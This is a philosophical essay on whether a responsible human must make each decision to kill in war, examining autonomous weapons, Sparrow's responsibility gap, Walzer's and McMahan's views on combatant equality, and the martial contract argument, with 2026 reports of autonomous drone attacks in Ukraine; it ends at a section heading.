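# Human accountability for killing in war: must a responsible person decide?

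## The claim, the weapons and the rules of war

Many philosophers, lawyers and governments hold that a machine must never make the decision to kill a person in war, and that the decision must be made by a human who will have to answer for it afterwards. This view belongs to just war theory, the body of moral argument about when and how people may fight wars. It became more important in practice once armed forces began to build weapons that find their own targets. Governments have discussed those weapons at the United Nations for years without producing binding rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that the latest talks, among 128 countries, ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia had blocked formal negotiations, and the talks will continue until 2028.

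Much of the philosophical debate goes back to an imagined case in *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007). An uncrewed aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly indicated that they want to surrender. They pose no immediate threat. Sparrow stipulates that there was no targeting error or confusion in the orders, and that the system fully understood the situation and what the bombs would do. It also had reasons for the attack. Perhaps guarding prisoners would have been too great a burden, or the attack would frighten soldiers who saw it, or the machine was avenging robots the enemy had destroyed. None of these reasons justifies the killing, and a human pilot who did the same would face a charge of war crimes.

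Sparrow asks who should stand trial. He considers the machine, the people who programmed it, the officer who ordered its use, and nobody at all, and he finds deep difficulties with each answer. If a sensor had failed or the orders had been muddled, investigators could look for a careless engineer or officer, but Sparrow's stipulations rule out these ordinary kinds of carelessness and leave only the machine's choice. He also thinks this question comes before the other ethical questions about such weapons, because if nobody can justly answer for what the weapons do, using them is wrong and the other questions need not arise.

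### Weapons that choose their targets

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A missile that steers itself onto a tank a pilot has picked does not qualify, because the pilot selected the target.

*Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on these weapons, sorts weapons by a person's place in the decision "loop". An in-the-loop weapon, such as a pistol, does nothing until someone acts. An on-the-loop weapon does part of the work itself, but a person can always step in. The entry's example is a self-aiming rifle that picks the moment to fire at a target its user has selected. Out-of-the-loop weapons, the autonomous ones, select and engage targets by themselves once somebody has switched them on. The entry says the difference between on the loop and out of the loop is only a matter of degree. A sentry gun fires at anything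 that moves within a set area, but the commander who turned it on can also turn it off. The entry still counts the gun as autonomous because it selects and engages targets by itself while it is on. It also counts the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoot down incoming missiles and rockets, as autonomous because the crews who may be watching can't keep up with them.

An autonomous weapon doesn't need much intelligence. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, described a range that runs from the anti-personnel mine, which goes off when a sensor registers pressure, to human beings and theoretical machines that would match them. If autonomous weapons are just elaborate landmines, it is hard to see why they cause such concern, and if they need a human being's capacities, the problem seems remote. Sparrow's working definition therefore covers the middle of the range. It describes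 a weapon that identifies possible targets and chooses among them without human oversight, and that is complex enough that, even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what it will attack and why.

That last condition excludes the Phalanx, which Sparrow regards as merely automatic. So two reasonable definitions classify a gun that navies have used for decades differently. States have not settled the matter either. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) cited the UN's disarmament office as saying that no generally accepted definition exists. The choice of definition affects the argument about responsibility. Nobody is much puzzled about who is responsible for a landmine, so the claim that nobody can be responsible for "autonomous weapons" looks false if the term covers mines and sentry guns,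 but more plausible if it covers only machines whose choices surprise the people who use them.

Armed forces have practical reasons to want such machines. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot or destroy the satellites that carry it, and a submarine that keeps in touch with a distant operator risks giving away its position. Air combat may require decisions faster than people can make them. Sparrow noted both pressures in 2007 and expected them to gradually displace human approval. The war in Ukraine has added another pressure because drone pilots have become prime targets, according to Kramer (2026) in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*.

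Reports from 2026 describe a handful of fully autonomous attacks and many partly autonomous ones. On July 6 a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian officers and drone experts told Kramer that its operators had programmed it to fly to a particular gas station, where it chose its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks. It then crashed into a wall. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarised the evidence: the drones in the group had no antennas and sent no radio signals, and the one that killed carried a small Nvidia computer with terrain images and code for recognising targets. This evidence comes from one side in the war, though reporters did photograph the same kind of computer in two other wrecks. The evidence for an earlier case is thinner. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) described a Ukrainian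 drone developer's claim that ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers in a test near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. The government in Kyiv has not confirmed the claim, and InternetUA added that the deaths were inferred from a "couple" of dead soldiers whom piloted drones found afterwards. At scale, both armies use software only for the last stretch of an attack, after a pilot has picked the target. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, judged in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield but plausibly could within a few years.

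The Zaporizhzhia drone was much simpler than Sparrow's aircraft. It could recognise certain kinds of object, but nothing in the reports suggests that it weighed reasons for and against an attack. A person had chosen the gas station. If the station was a civilian object, as local officials say, then whoever sent the drone had done wrong before the software selected anything, and a prosecutor could start with that person. Sparrow's case is harder because there may be no one who did wrong in sending the aircraft. An officer might have sent it against soldiers who were still fighting, which is ordinary in war, and the soldiers might have surrendered before it arrived.

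### The rules that the bombing breaks

Just war theory separates the decision to go to war from the conduct of the fighting. Its rules for the decision, called *jus ad bellum*, apply mainly to political leaders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* lists six. A state must have a just cause, such as defence against attack, and must actually be fighting for that cause. The proper authority must make the decision and declare it publicly. War must be the last resort, it must have some prospect of success, and its expected good must be worth the harm.

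*Jus in bello* governs conduct within a war and binds commanders and soldiers. An army with a good cause can still commit crimes, so we can tell that the bombing in Sparrow's case was a crime without knowing what the war was about. Several rules of *jus in bello* apply to the case.

Distinction, also called discrimination, requires soldiers to aim attacks only at combatants and military objects. The political theorist Michael Walzer, whose account of war as a human practice underlies half of the argument against autonomous weapons, describes legitimate targets as those "engaged in harm". Lawful attacks sometimes kill civilians as a side effect, but nobody may aim at them. Applying the rule takes good eyesight and considerable judgment. Sparrow points out that a machine would have to tell an assault rifle from a folded umbrella. It would also have to allow for places where men carry rifles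 as a matter of honour, and for old tanks that children climb on in playgrounds.

Proportionality limits the side effects. The harm that an attacker expects to cause to civilians must not be excessive relative to the military advantage expected. There is no fixed rate of exchange. As Sparrow explains, the number of civilian deaths that an attack may knowingly cause depends on what destroying the target would achieve, whether the chance will come again, what weapons are at hand and whether some other route leads to the same objective. (The requirement in *jus ad bellum* that a war be worth its harm also goes by the name of proportionality, but it concerns the war as a whole.)

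The principle of necessity forbids destruction beyond what the military aim requires. An attack can break this rule even when no civilians are nearby, for instance if a less destructive means would have achieved the same aim.

Finally, the law protects people who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks on anyone who has indicated a desire to surrender or who is out of the fight for another reason, such as wounds or capture. The moral reason is close to the one behind distinction. A soldier who has surrendered is no longer engaged in harm, so the reason for attacking that soldier no longer applies.

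The attack on the column in Sparrow's example fails only some of these tests. The men are enemy soldiers and no civilians appear in the story, so a system that checked only for uniforms and bystanders would not rule out the attack. The attack is a crime because the soldiers had signalled shortly before it that they were surrendering, which made it unlawful to attack them.

Two styles of moral reasoning support rules of this kind. Consequentialist reasoning holds that an act is right if no alternative open to the agent would have had better results. Deontological reasoning holds that people have duties to one another that good results do not simply cancel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds both in *jus ad bellum*, where just cause, right intention and proper authority are matters of duty, while last resort, prospect of success and proportionality require predicting consequences.

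Suppose guarding the surrendering soldiers would tie up a platoon, and more people would die elsewhere without it than there are men in the column. A consequentialist has to take that difference in deaths seriously, but may still oppose the bombing because of its further consequences, since enemies who expect to die if they surrender will fight to the end. For a deontologist, a soldier who has surrendered has a claim not to be killed, even if the platoon is needed elsewhere.

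The debate about the weapons has the same division. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that future machines, free of fear and anger, may obey the rules of war better than human soldiers do. Sparrow replies that calling machines ethical because they behave better than human soldiers relies on an essentially consequentialist framework. In his earlier paper, he defends the demand for a responsible person on both deontological and consequentialist grounds: respect for the enemy, and the likely effect on warfare if courts had nobody to prosecute.

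### What "responsible" means

The word "responsible" covers several relations between a person and an event, and it is easy to prove one and claim another. Sparrow says that justice in war requires moral and legal responsibility, not just causal responsibility. Responsibility that comes with a role should also be treated separately, because armies depend on it.

A person or thing is causally responsible for an event if it helped bring the event about. In Sparrow's case, the aircraft, the bombs, the officer who ordered the flight, the programmers and the factory that built the engine are all causally responsible for the deaths. A landslide can also be causally responsible for deaths. Everyone in the debate agrees that a machine can be causally responsible for a killing, but this does not establish who, if anyone, is to blame.

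Role-based responsibility is the set of duties attached to a post. The commander of the base from which the aircraft flew is responsible for the aircraft in this sense, and must find out what happened in the bombing, report it and ground similar aircraft. The commander would have these duties even if a predecessor had launched the aircraft and nobody had been at fault. As long as the army fills the post, somebody holds this kind of responsibility, which helps to explain why "the commander is responsible" can sound like a complete answer. That answer identifies who must deal with the killing but leaves open whether that person did anything wrong.

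A person is morally responsible for an act if others can fairly praise or blame them for it. This usually requires that the person controlled whether the act happened and knew, or was in a position to know, enough about what they were doing. A human pilot who bombed the column would easily meet both conditions. The officer who sent the autonomous aircraft controlled the launch but not the choice to bomb men who were surrendering, and may have had no particular reason to expect it. The programmers had even less control and knowledge. Sparrow appeals to both conditions when he denies that programmers are responsible for results they could "neither control nor predict".

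Whether the officer is to blame depends largely on what the officer was "in a position to know". If the same type of aircraft had killed prisoners the month before, an officer who launched it again would clearly be to blame. Critics of Sparrow can add that a person who launches a weapon they know to be unpredictable does so knowingly and with full control. Sparrow describes the aircraft as having something like control and knowledge, but blaming it still seems pointless. He attributes this to the difficulty of imagining a machine that suffers when punished.

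Legal responsibility is liability under a rule that a court can apply. Serious crimes normally require *mens rea*, a guilty mind, such as an intention to kill. *Warfare* reports the worry that a machine has no guilty mind, which makes criminal law hard to apply to what it does. The entry suggests that the person who decided to use the weapon is a better defendant than the weapon, but grants that this may seem unfair when the weapon does something unforeseeable. Small Wars Journal adds the manufacturer and the state that authorised the weapon as candidates for liability.

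Legal and moral responsibility can differ. A legislature could make the launching officer liable for whatever an autonomous aircraft does. Someone would then always be legally responsible, but it would be just as doubtful whether the officer deserved punishment. Sparrow considers such an arrangement and objects that it risks a grave injustice to the officer.

Being answerable is also different from being punishable. People are answerable if they owe others an account of what they did and why, and punishable if others may fairly sanction them. People usually use "accountability" without separating the two, and Sparrow relies on each at different points. He says responsibility matters because the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were, but he argues that the machine cannot be the responsible party because nobody could punish it.

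Sparrow's own case shows that a person can answer for a decision without deserving punishment for it. If the officer had insisted on thorough tests, given a lawful order and had every reason to trust the aircraft, it would be unfair to put her in prison. She could still face the families, explain why she sent it and accept the decision as hers. The aircraft's stored data might show exactly why the bombs fell, but it would not give the families a person who owed them that explanation.

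The argument against autonomous weapons may require only that someone be answerable, and a careful army can perhaps meet that requirement. If it requires that someone be punishable for every death, many ordinary wartime deaths don't meet it either. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody can justly be held responsible, but he objects to weapons for which that is the typical result.

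### The case in numbered steps

Two independent arguments support requiring a human decision, so a critic has to answer both.

Strand A starts from the nature of war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines war as armed conflict between political communities and describes it as fundamentally about which group of people gets to rule a territory. If war is a human affair in this sense, its unusual permission to kill may belong only to the humans who take part in it. Step A5 below needs care, because Sparrow concedes that the strongest form of a related argument, about respect for the enemy, works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is just the means by which an officer kills, the killer is still a human participant.

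A1. Killing a person is wrong unless a special permission applies, and war supplies one.

A2. War gives this permission only to its human participants, because war is a practice among people who fight under shared rules.

A3. A machine is not a participant in that practice and does not hold the permission itself.

A4. Human participants cannot pass their permission to a machine.

A5. When an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a person, the machine makes the decision to kill.

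A6. Therefore a killing by an autonomous weapon falls outside war's permission, even if a soldier could lawfully have shot the same target.

Strand B starts from what justice requires after a death, and "responsible" here means morally responsible. Its negative steps rule out the candidates for responsibility in Sparrow's case one at a time, so the argument fails if even one of them can fairly be held responsible.

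B1. Killing in war is just only if some person can fairly answer for it.

B2. To answer fairly for a killing, a person must have had enough control over it and enough knowledge of it.

B3. The people who design and program an autonomous weapon can neither control nor predict its particular attacks.

B4. The officer who sends it into action cannot do so either.

B5. The machine makes the choice, but it is not something that anyone can fairly blame or punish.

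B6. Therefore nobody can fairly answer for what an autonomous weapon does. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

B7. Therefore the use of autonomous weapons violates *jus in bello*.

Both strands so far only rule out leaving the decision to a machine. The positive claim that a human being must decide requires a further premise, because a person who approves whatever targets the software proposes may supply very little of what the machine lacked.

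C1. A decision by a human participant who controls and understands the attack provides both the permission that is missing according to strand A and the answerable person who is missing according to strand B.

C2. Therefore, where armies may kill at all, a responsible human being must make the decision to kill.

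## War as a practice among human participants

Step A2, which reserves war's permission to kill for human participants, draws on the account of soldiers in Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Walzer starts from the observation that people hold soldiers to strict standards about how they fight but mostly don't blame them for the war itself, even when their own country started it.

One of Walzer's examples is Erwin Rommel, who fought for Hitler in a war of aggression. In October 1942 Hitler ordered his forces to kill at once any enemy soldiers they met behind the German line. Rommel burned the order, and his biographers praise him for it. Walzer thinks this praise would be very odd if Rommel's ordinary fighting had been murder. He would then resemble a man who breaks into a house, kills some of the family and spares the grandmother. People don't see Rommel that way because they judge him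 mainly under *jus in bello* and blame his rulers for the war.

Walzer calls war a "rule-governed activity". Its central permission gives soldiers on both sides an equal right to kill each other, whichever side's cause is just. Philosophers call this the moral equality of combatants. One group of prohibitions limits when and how soldiers may kill, and another limits whom they may kill. The war convention is Walzer's name for the norms, laws, customs and shared judgments about military conduct. He argues that if soldiers on both sides did not share this right to kill, fighting would no longer have rules of its own and would become a matter of crimes and their punishment.

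### How soldiers lose their immunity

Walzer holds that everyone starts with a right not to be attacked. People lose that right when they bear arms "effectively", because they then pose a danger to others. They can lose it without being guilty of anything or doing anything dangerous at that moment. A conscript may have had few options, but Walzer says he has still allowed himself to be made into a dangerous man. Workers in a tank factory lose part of their immunity, so an enemy may attack them in the factory but not at home. Workers in a food-processing plant keep their immunity, because soldiers need food like everyone else.

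Walzer tests this account on what he calls "naked soldiers", enemies whom a soldier could easily have killed but didn't want to. He takes five cases from memoirs and letters. In one, the poet Wilfred Owen and his comrades held their fire when a lone German ran towards them, head down and arms stretched out, because he looked too funny. Robert Graves disliked the idea of shooting a German taking a bath, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the man. In Spain, George Orwell did not shoot a man who was holding up his trousers as he ran. Raleigh Trevelyan, at Anzio in Italy, told a comrade just to scare off a German who was wandering around enjoying the sunrise.

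The fullest account comes from Emilio Lussu, an Italian lieutenant in the First World War. He had crept to a position above the Austrian trenches and was watching the men drink their morning coffee. He took aim at a young officer, who then lit a cigarette, and Lussu wanted one too. He knew it was his duty to fire, but he felt that leading a hundred men against another hundred was different from picking out one man and killing him, which seemed to him like murder.

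Walzer sympathises with all five men, but he thinks each of them would have been permitted to shoot. War is the enterprise of soldiers as a class, and a soldier in the bath still belongs to that class. The men who refused were being kind, and did less than the rules allowed. On Walzer's reading, the stories show only that human soldiers sometimes spare people they may kill. Even though an autonomous weapon might have fired every time, the stories don't show that a killing is wrong when nobody was in a position to feel reluctant about it.

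### From soldiers to machines

Walzer wrote about soldiers, and these chapters contain no argument about machines that choose targets. What follows is a reconstruction from his premises.

A soldier's loss of immunity explains who may be killed, but not who may kill them. If a soldier's cousin travels to the front and shoots him over an inheritance, the cousin can't plead that the victim was a legitimate target, because a killer needs a licence too. Walzer says that soldiers may kill men "whom we know to be victims", and that we could hardly understand this entitlement unless the killers were victims as well. He bases the entitlement on mutual consent when soldiers fight freely and choose each other as enemies, as knights supposedly did, and on "a shared servitude" when states compel or persuade people to fight.

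A machine has neither basis for a licence to kill. It can't consent to a fight, and it isn't a victim of the war, because it has no life for the war to interrupt or end. It also doesn't serve a state as Walzer's soldier does. That soldier obeys out of fear, patriotism and a habit of keeping the law, and can still burn a criminal order. So if a machine really does decide to kill, it does so without a licence.

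The reconstruction assumes that consent and servitude are the only possible bases for the licence, which Walzer doesn't say. Several of his remarks also count against it. For example, he describes war as a relation "between political entities and their human instruments". If states are the parties to a war and soldiers are their instruments, a state that replaces some of its instruments with others has not obviously left the practice. The word "human" may be a condition, or it may just describe the armies Walzer knew.

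Walzer also denies that that shared humanity by itself explains the rules of war, since criminals are human too but have no equal right to shoot at the police. He thinks a soldier recognises an enemy as a man who is not a criminal and is as blameless for the war as the soldier himself. But a machine is also blameless for the war. A defender of the reconstruction can reply that a conscript is the kind of being who could have been to blame, whereas a machine, like a landslide, is not. This is a fair reply, but the machine's defect is now that nobody can hold it responsible. That is strand B's claim, so the two strands are no longer fully independent.

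Another of Walzer's lines, that war "has human agents as well as human victims", supports the case less than it appears to. He is attacking the poetic image of war as a giant that kills people of its own accord. By agents he mainly means the leaders who start wars, and his point is that we can call them criminals, which would be equally true if they sent machines.

### Three senses of "intrinsically human"

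People who say that war is intrinsically human may be making any of three claims.

The descriptive claim is that war has so far been something that humans do. Coker (2018), in *Still 'the human thing'?*, traces it to the Greek historian Thucydides, who called war *to anthropon*, the human thing, and offered no other definition. Coker points to the stories, religions and heroes that make people willing to die for a territory. But he doesn't think humans have ever fought alone. The German army used 2.7 million horses in the Second World War, which greatly extended what soldiers could do but were not agents as soldiers are. He expects machines to go further and become collaborators rather than tools, so he leaves open how long Thucydides will be right.

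The constitutive claim holds that human participation is part of what makes something war. Library of Social Science's *War Between Corporate Subjects* (2015) presents a strong version, treating warfare as reciprocal self-sacrifice in which each side's willingness to die gives it, at least figuratively, a licence to kill. On this view, a machine that kills is not waging war, because it has nothing to sacrifice.

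The moral claim is that war ought to stay human, regardless of its history or how we define it. Mark Gubrud defends this claim in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which campaigns against autonomous weapons but has not endorsed the essay. Gubrud writes that conflict "is, and must remain, human".

Landmines test both claims because they kill without anyone choosing the victim. They fit the descriptive claim only in the sense that a person laid them, and by that standard a war in which officers launch autonomous weapons would be human too. They are a serious problem for the constitutive claim, because armies that lay mines are still at war and soldiers killed by mines are casualties of that war. If every killing had to come from someone who risked death in return, much ordinary warfare would not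 count as war.

The moral claim is easier to reconcile with mines, because its supporters can say that mines are wrong. Gubrud wants at least one person to be accountable for each use of force against a particular target at a particular time and place. He denies that a commander can accept this responsibility in advance for attacks in circumstances that nobody can fully anticipate. A mine fails that standard if we take it literally. But Gubrud makes exceptions for weapons that are not so different. He would let guns such as the Phalanx fire automatically when they are directly protecting people under human supervision. He also notes that the treaty banning cluster munitions exempts some weapons whose few submunitions each detect and attack a single target, and he finds it unclear why these don't count as autonomous. Even a committed supporter of the principle seems to weigh it against the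 lives that an exception would save.

Mercenaries raise a different difficulty. They are human, so they satisfy the descriptive claim, and they can make the decisions that Gubrud wants people to make, but they don't fit neatly into Walzer's account. If both armies consist of mercenaries, Walzer can say that they have chosen each other as enemies. If mercenaries fight conscripts, however, the mercenaries are not victims in his sense, and the conscripts have consented to nothing. Either the mercenaries have no licence to kill, or a fighter can get one simply by fighting for a side. Most people would probably choose the second answer, since otherwise the licence of a volunteer who joined for the pay would be in doubt too. Defenders of A2 then need another reason to exclude machines, because machines also fight for a side.

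If two states sent only machines into an empty desert and agreed that the winner would get a disputed province, the descriptive claim would be out of date. This would still be a war if war is armed conflict between political communities, but not if war is reciprocal sacrifice. Whether it counts as a war matters little here, because nobody dies and nobody needs permission to kill. Walzer discusses a similar case, the combat between champions such as David and Goliath. Medieval writers recommended single combat because it was better for one man to fall than the whole army, and using machines would spare that man too.

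Gubrud would still forbid the desert war. He says we can't turn robots loose on other robots as a proxy for our own conflicts, because rival systems will interact in ways no one has foreseen, the resulting arms race will be hard to stop, and violence, once begun, commits the people behind it. These predictions are serious worries about real armies, but they are weak objections to the imagined case, in which the agreement holds and the machines stay in the desert.

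### Whether a practice can supply a rule

War is a practice that people made and can change. Walzer himself calls the war convention a human artifact and says its details are open to revision. If wars have so far had only human participants, an army that delegates killing to machines may be changing the practice. But changing a practice is not in itself wrong. For example, two chess players who agree to let the bishop move like a rook wrong no one, even though they are no longer playing chess.

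Defenders of A2 can answer that leaving the rules of war matters more than leaving the rules of chess, because people who leave the rules of war are back in ordinary morality, which forbids killing. A state that wants machines to make these decisions therefore has to show that the permission its soldiers have always had covers this new activity. This seems right, but it only settles who has to make the argument. If states agreed to extend the permission, we would still need to know whether that agreement was wrong.

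Walzer separates rules about how soldiers may kill from rules about whom they may kill, which suggests how he might have approached the question. The first kind are local and change with technology, while he thinks the second are more closely connected to universal ideas of right and wrong. He describes warriors who fight with unfeathered arrows, which fly badly and kill few people. The first warrior to use feathers breaks a good rule and deserves condemnation. But if the tribes decided together to allow feathers, he says, they would violate no basic moral principle, because the warriors killed would already have been open to attack.

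A ban on autonomous weapons looks more like the rule about feathers. It concerns the means of killing, and it protects, among others, soldiers whom the enemy may lawfully shoot anyway. One would have to show that even a legitimate target has a claim against being killed by a machine's decision to place the ban among the deeper rules. Thomas Nagel's account of how we may treat our enemies offers one basis for such a claim. But any such basis would come from morality in general, and the fact that wars have always had human participants would not strengthen it.

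ICRAC, by contrast, declared the rule without deriving it. Its founding statement had only proposed discussing whether machines should be allowed to decide to kill. Its later Berlin Statement declared that it was unacceptable for machines to make this decision, and that at least one human being must be personally responsible and legally accountable for each decision to kill. Gubrud acknowledges that nobody claimed to have proved this principle from law, philosophy or science, but says a new principle was necessary because the threat was new. He expected that an almost universal repugnance at the idea of machines deciding to kill would drive the campaign.

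He also concedes that the older rules probably don't support a complete ban. Human soldiers make mistakes about distinction and proportionality too, and a robot that could recognise armed men might well kill fewer bystanders than a 500-pound bomb dropped on the roof.

States can make law by agreeing to declare a rule, but the declaration gives a government that doesn't feel the repugnance no reason to accept the rule. Gubrud's best reason is that people can always decide they have had enough of a war, while machines built around military goals might not be able to tell when to give up. That is a good reason for people to keep the power to stop a war. But a government could keep that power while its weapons chose their own targets, so the reason doesn't show that a person must make each decision to kill.

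### McMahan's attack on moral equality

The arguments so far depend on Walzer's view of human soldiers, which the philosopher Jeff McMahan rejects. In *The Ethics of Killing in War*, McMahan (2004) distinguishes "just combatants", who fight in a just war, from "unjust combatants", whose war lacks a just cause. He holds that unjust combatants have no moral right to kill, however carefully they follow the rules.

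McMahan's main argument, in *On the Moral Equality of Combatants*, starts with self-defense outside war. Suppose a malicious person attacks you and you fight back. You now pose a danger to your attacker, but you have not lost your right not to be attacked. So posing a danger isn't enough to make a person lose that right. McMahan concludes that soldiers who defend their country against an unjust invasion keep this right too. They are innocent in a sense that Walzer accepts, because they have done nothing that entails the loss of their rights. Invaders who kill only soldiers therefore still kill innocent people, and McMahan doubts that they can satisfy the requirements of distinction or proportionality.

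McMahan makes three objections to the appeal to consent, one of the two bases that Walzer gives for the soldier's licence. The appeal assumes that soldiers agree to fight each other, as boxers do. McMahan replies that people who are defending their homes do not agree to let invaders kill them. Even if they did, consent alone doesn't usually make killing permissible, which is why it is wrong to kill a willing opponent in a duel. And a war for an unjust cause has other victims, who never agreed to fight. This last objection applies even when two mercenary armies fight for control of some territory. The mercenaries may not wrong each other, but they still act wrongly if they are helping someone to seize territory that belongs to others.

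The appeal to servitude treats soldiers like gladiators. If someone threatens to kill you unless you kill a stranger, the threat may excuse you, but it doesn't give you a right to kill the stranger. McMahan allows that real gladiators may have been different. If both refused to fight, both would die, so each had a better chance of surviving if both fought, and perhaps each was permitted to try to win. Armies are almost never in this position, because commanders hardly ever kill most of their own men for refusing. These objections also weaken the reconstruction from Walzer, which excluded machines because they lack consent and servitude. If neither gives human soldiers a licence to kill, lacking them doesn't make machines different from human soldiers.

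Other defences of the ordinary soldier are that an army works badly if each soldier judges the war for himself, and that a private knows little about the reasons for it. McMahan replies that we defer to courts because they have impartial procedures for establishing guilt, and that governments have no comparable procedures for deciding whether to go to war. He adds that soldiers who are about to kill strangers need good evidence that the killing is permissible. If they are fighting in a country that has invaded nobody, and the local people are sheltering their enemies, they have some evidence against their cause.

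McMahan doesn't want the law to follow his moral view for now. He argues in *The Sources and Status of Just War Principles* that the law must give both sides the same permission to kill because no court can decide during a war which side is in the right. Unjust combatants usually believe, or at least say, that their war is just, so they would claim any permission that the law gave only to just combatants. The law therefore has to permit some killing that is morally wrong. McMahan would like an international court that could rule on the justice of wars, and he thinks the law might then change.

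*Reconnoitering Combatant Moral Equality* (Wertheimer, 2007) describes Walzer's 2006 reply to McMahan and McMahan's answer. Walzer accepted McMahan's account of responsibility in peacetime but denied that it applied in war. He argued that war forces people into collectives and makes it impossible to attend to each person's moral standing. McMahan had suggested that coalition troops in the 1991 Gulf War should have taken extra risks to spare Iraqi conscripts, who were less responsible for the invasion of Kuwait than the volunteers of the Republican Guard. Walzer imagined a battle in which conscripts rush in to protect the Guard's flank, and said he would like to hear McMahan explain to the American soldiers that they must now fight more gently on one side than on the other. McMahan answered with the example of an army of abducted and drugged children. He said a commander could sensibly ask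 his troops to take risks to avoid killing the children, even though they are as dangerous as adults.

Soldiers can sometimes act on differences in responsibility, as McMahan says, but reluctant conscripts are not as easy to recognise as children. Walzer and McMahan also use examples for different purposes. In *Prefaces and Postscripts*, Luban argues that Walzer's historical cases serve different philosophical ends from the imaginary "toy" cases of analytic philosophers. The difficulty for Walzer is that a rule can be the only workable one on a battlefield and still permit people to do wrong. McMahan says this about the equal right to kill, and Walzer's examples don't refute him.

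Other writers take either side of this dispute or a position in between. Finkelstein argues in *Killing in War and the Moral Equality Thesis* that the rule of law would not apply in war without the equal right to kill. Barry and Christie hold in *The Moral Equality of Combatants* that soldiers on opposite sides are moral equals in some but not all cases. Lazar finds in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory* that McMahan's premises lead to a "disturbing vision" of the morality of war.

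Wertheimer thinks that both Walzer and McMahan misread the law. The treaties don't punish soldiers for killing enemy soldiers, but he thinks this doesn't give soldiers a right to kill. He argues that if your enemy had a right to kill you, you would have no right to stop him. States have simpler reasons to protect captured soldiers from punishment. Soldiers who expect punishment are slower to surrender, and every government wants the enemy to treat the soldiers it captures well.

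### What survives if McMahan is right

If McMahan is right, the version of strand A that comes from Walzer fails. Unjust combatants take part in war as human beings but have no moral permission to kill, so human participation is not sufficient for that permission. It doesn't seem to be necessary either. For McMahan, people become liable to attack when they are morally responsible for an unjust threat or for another wrong serious enough to justify war. That criterion concerns the target, whatever carries out the attack. An aggressor who is liable to be killed may have no more complaint against a drone that chose him than against a soldier who did. If the target is not liable, the killing is wrong whether a person or a machine decided on it.

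A legal version of the rule could survive. McMahan defends equal treatment in law on the practical grounds that it works better than the alternatives under present conditions, and states could reserve the decision to kill for humans on the same grounds. But the rule's justification would then depend on evidence about what machines and soldiers do, and states would have reason to revise the rule if that evidence changed.

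McMahan's view also gives a separate reason for keeping people in armies, which is that they can refuse to fight. In 1982 a group of Israeli soldiers refused to take part in the invasion of Lebanon, and twenty years later another group refused to serve in missions in the Occupied Territories. McMahan reports that these refusals did no apparent damage to Israel's ability to fight defensive wars, and he thinks that such refusals can shorten unjust wars and help deter new ones. A force made up mostly of autonomous weapons would have far fewer members who could refuse. Coker speculates that superintelligent weapons might one day "go on strike", but this is not yet a practical concern for governments.

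This check is limited because, as McMahan himself observes, mass refusals are rare and people have been willing to fight in almost any war. It also works at a different point from the one at issue in A2. The Israeli soldiers refused to go to Lebanon or to serve in the territories, and a drone's launch crew could likewise refuse before the drone selected anyone to kill.

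## Can the permission to kill pass to a machine?

Step A4 claims that a soldier can't hand the job of killing to a machine. This doesn't follow even if Walzer is right that soldiers on both sides have an equal permission to kill. The most developed argument for A4 comes from Skerker, Purves and Jenkins (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They suspect that many people find killing by robot grotesque because it breaks a "martial contract" between soldiers. They intend this objection to count against autonomous weapons even where the weapons would win a just war with the fewest deaths on all sides, but they leave open whether it outweighs the lives saved.

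### The martial contract

The argument starts with the police. People have a duty to protect one another's rights, and they meet much of it by supporting institutions such as police forces and armies. They do this by paying taxes and by ceding some of their claim-rights against the people who work there. These claim-rights put duties on others, so your claim-right not to be locked up gives everyone else a duty not to lock you up. When you cede it to the police, they gain a liberty-right, a permission to detain you without wronging you as long as they follow due process. Tourists cede similar claims to foreign police.

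On this account, soldiers give up their claim not to be attacked by enemy soldiers, because the enemy could not otherwise do for their own country what these soldiers do for theirs. The contract is a model of what the soldiers' role commits them to, not something they sign. They don't waive the right altogether, since that would let anyone kill them, even for private gain. The permission goes only to enemy combatants who follow the rules of war and represent a "basically just" state, one that largely respects its inhabitants' rights. That last condition makes the contract narrower than Walzer's moral equality, since under it Rommel would have had no permission to kill.

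With the steps spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

M1. Soldiers may attack enemy soldiers only because the enemy soldiers have ceded to them the right not to be attacked.

M2. A soldier can cede this right only to someone who can bear duties, which requires being able to weigh moral reasons and appreciate the value of human life.

M3. An artificial agent cannot appreciate the value of human life, so no soldier can cede the right to it.

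M4. A person who holds the permission cannot pass it to something that is unable to bear the duties that go with it.

M5. When an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a soldier, the weapon does the targeting, and the officer who deployed it does not.

M6. Therefore an officer who deploys an autonomous weapon against enemy soldiers breaks the contract and wrongs them.

The case for M2 is that permissions make sense only for beings that can also have duties. A landlord who may not build on her neighbour's property can understand and accept that rule, partly because she expects the neighbour to respect hers. Outward good behaviour isn't enough, since a boy who doesn't hit his brother because he fears punishment is obedient but not yet morally mature.

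Skerker and colleagues support M4 with examples from civilian life. A client who lets her accountant see her financial papers hasn't permitted him to send them to another firm. An executive negotiating a deal can't let his seven-year-old daughter make the decisions. In war, a wounded volunteer can't reasonably complain about the enemy soldier who shot him, but if a robot had shot him, he could reasonably resent the officer who sent it.

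### Conscripts and unreflective soldiers

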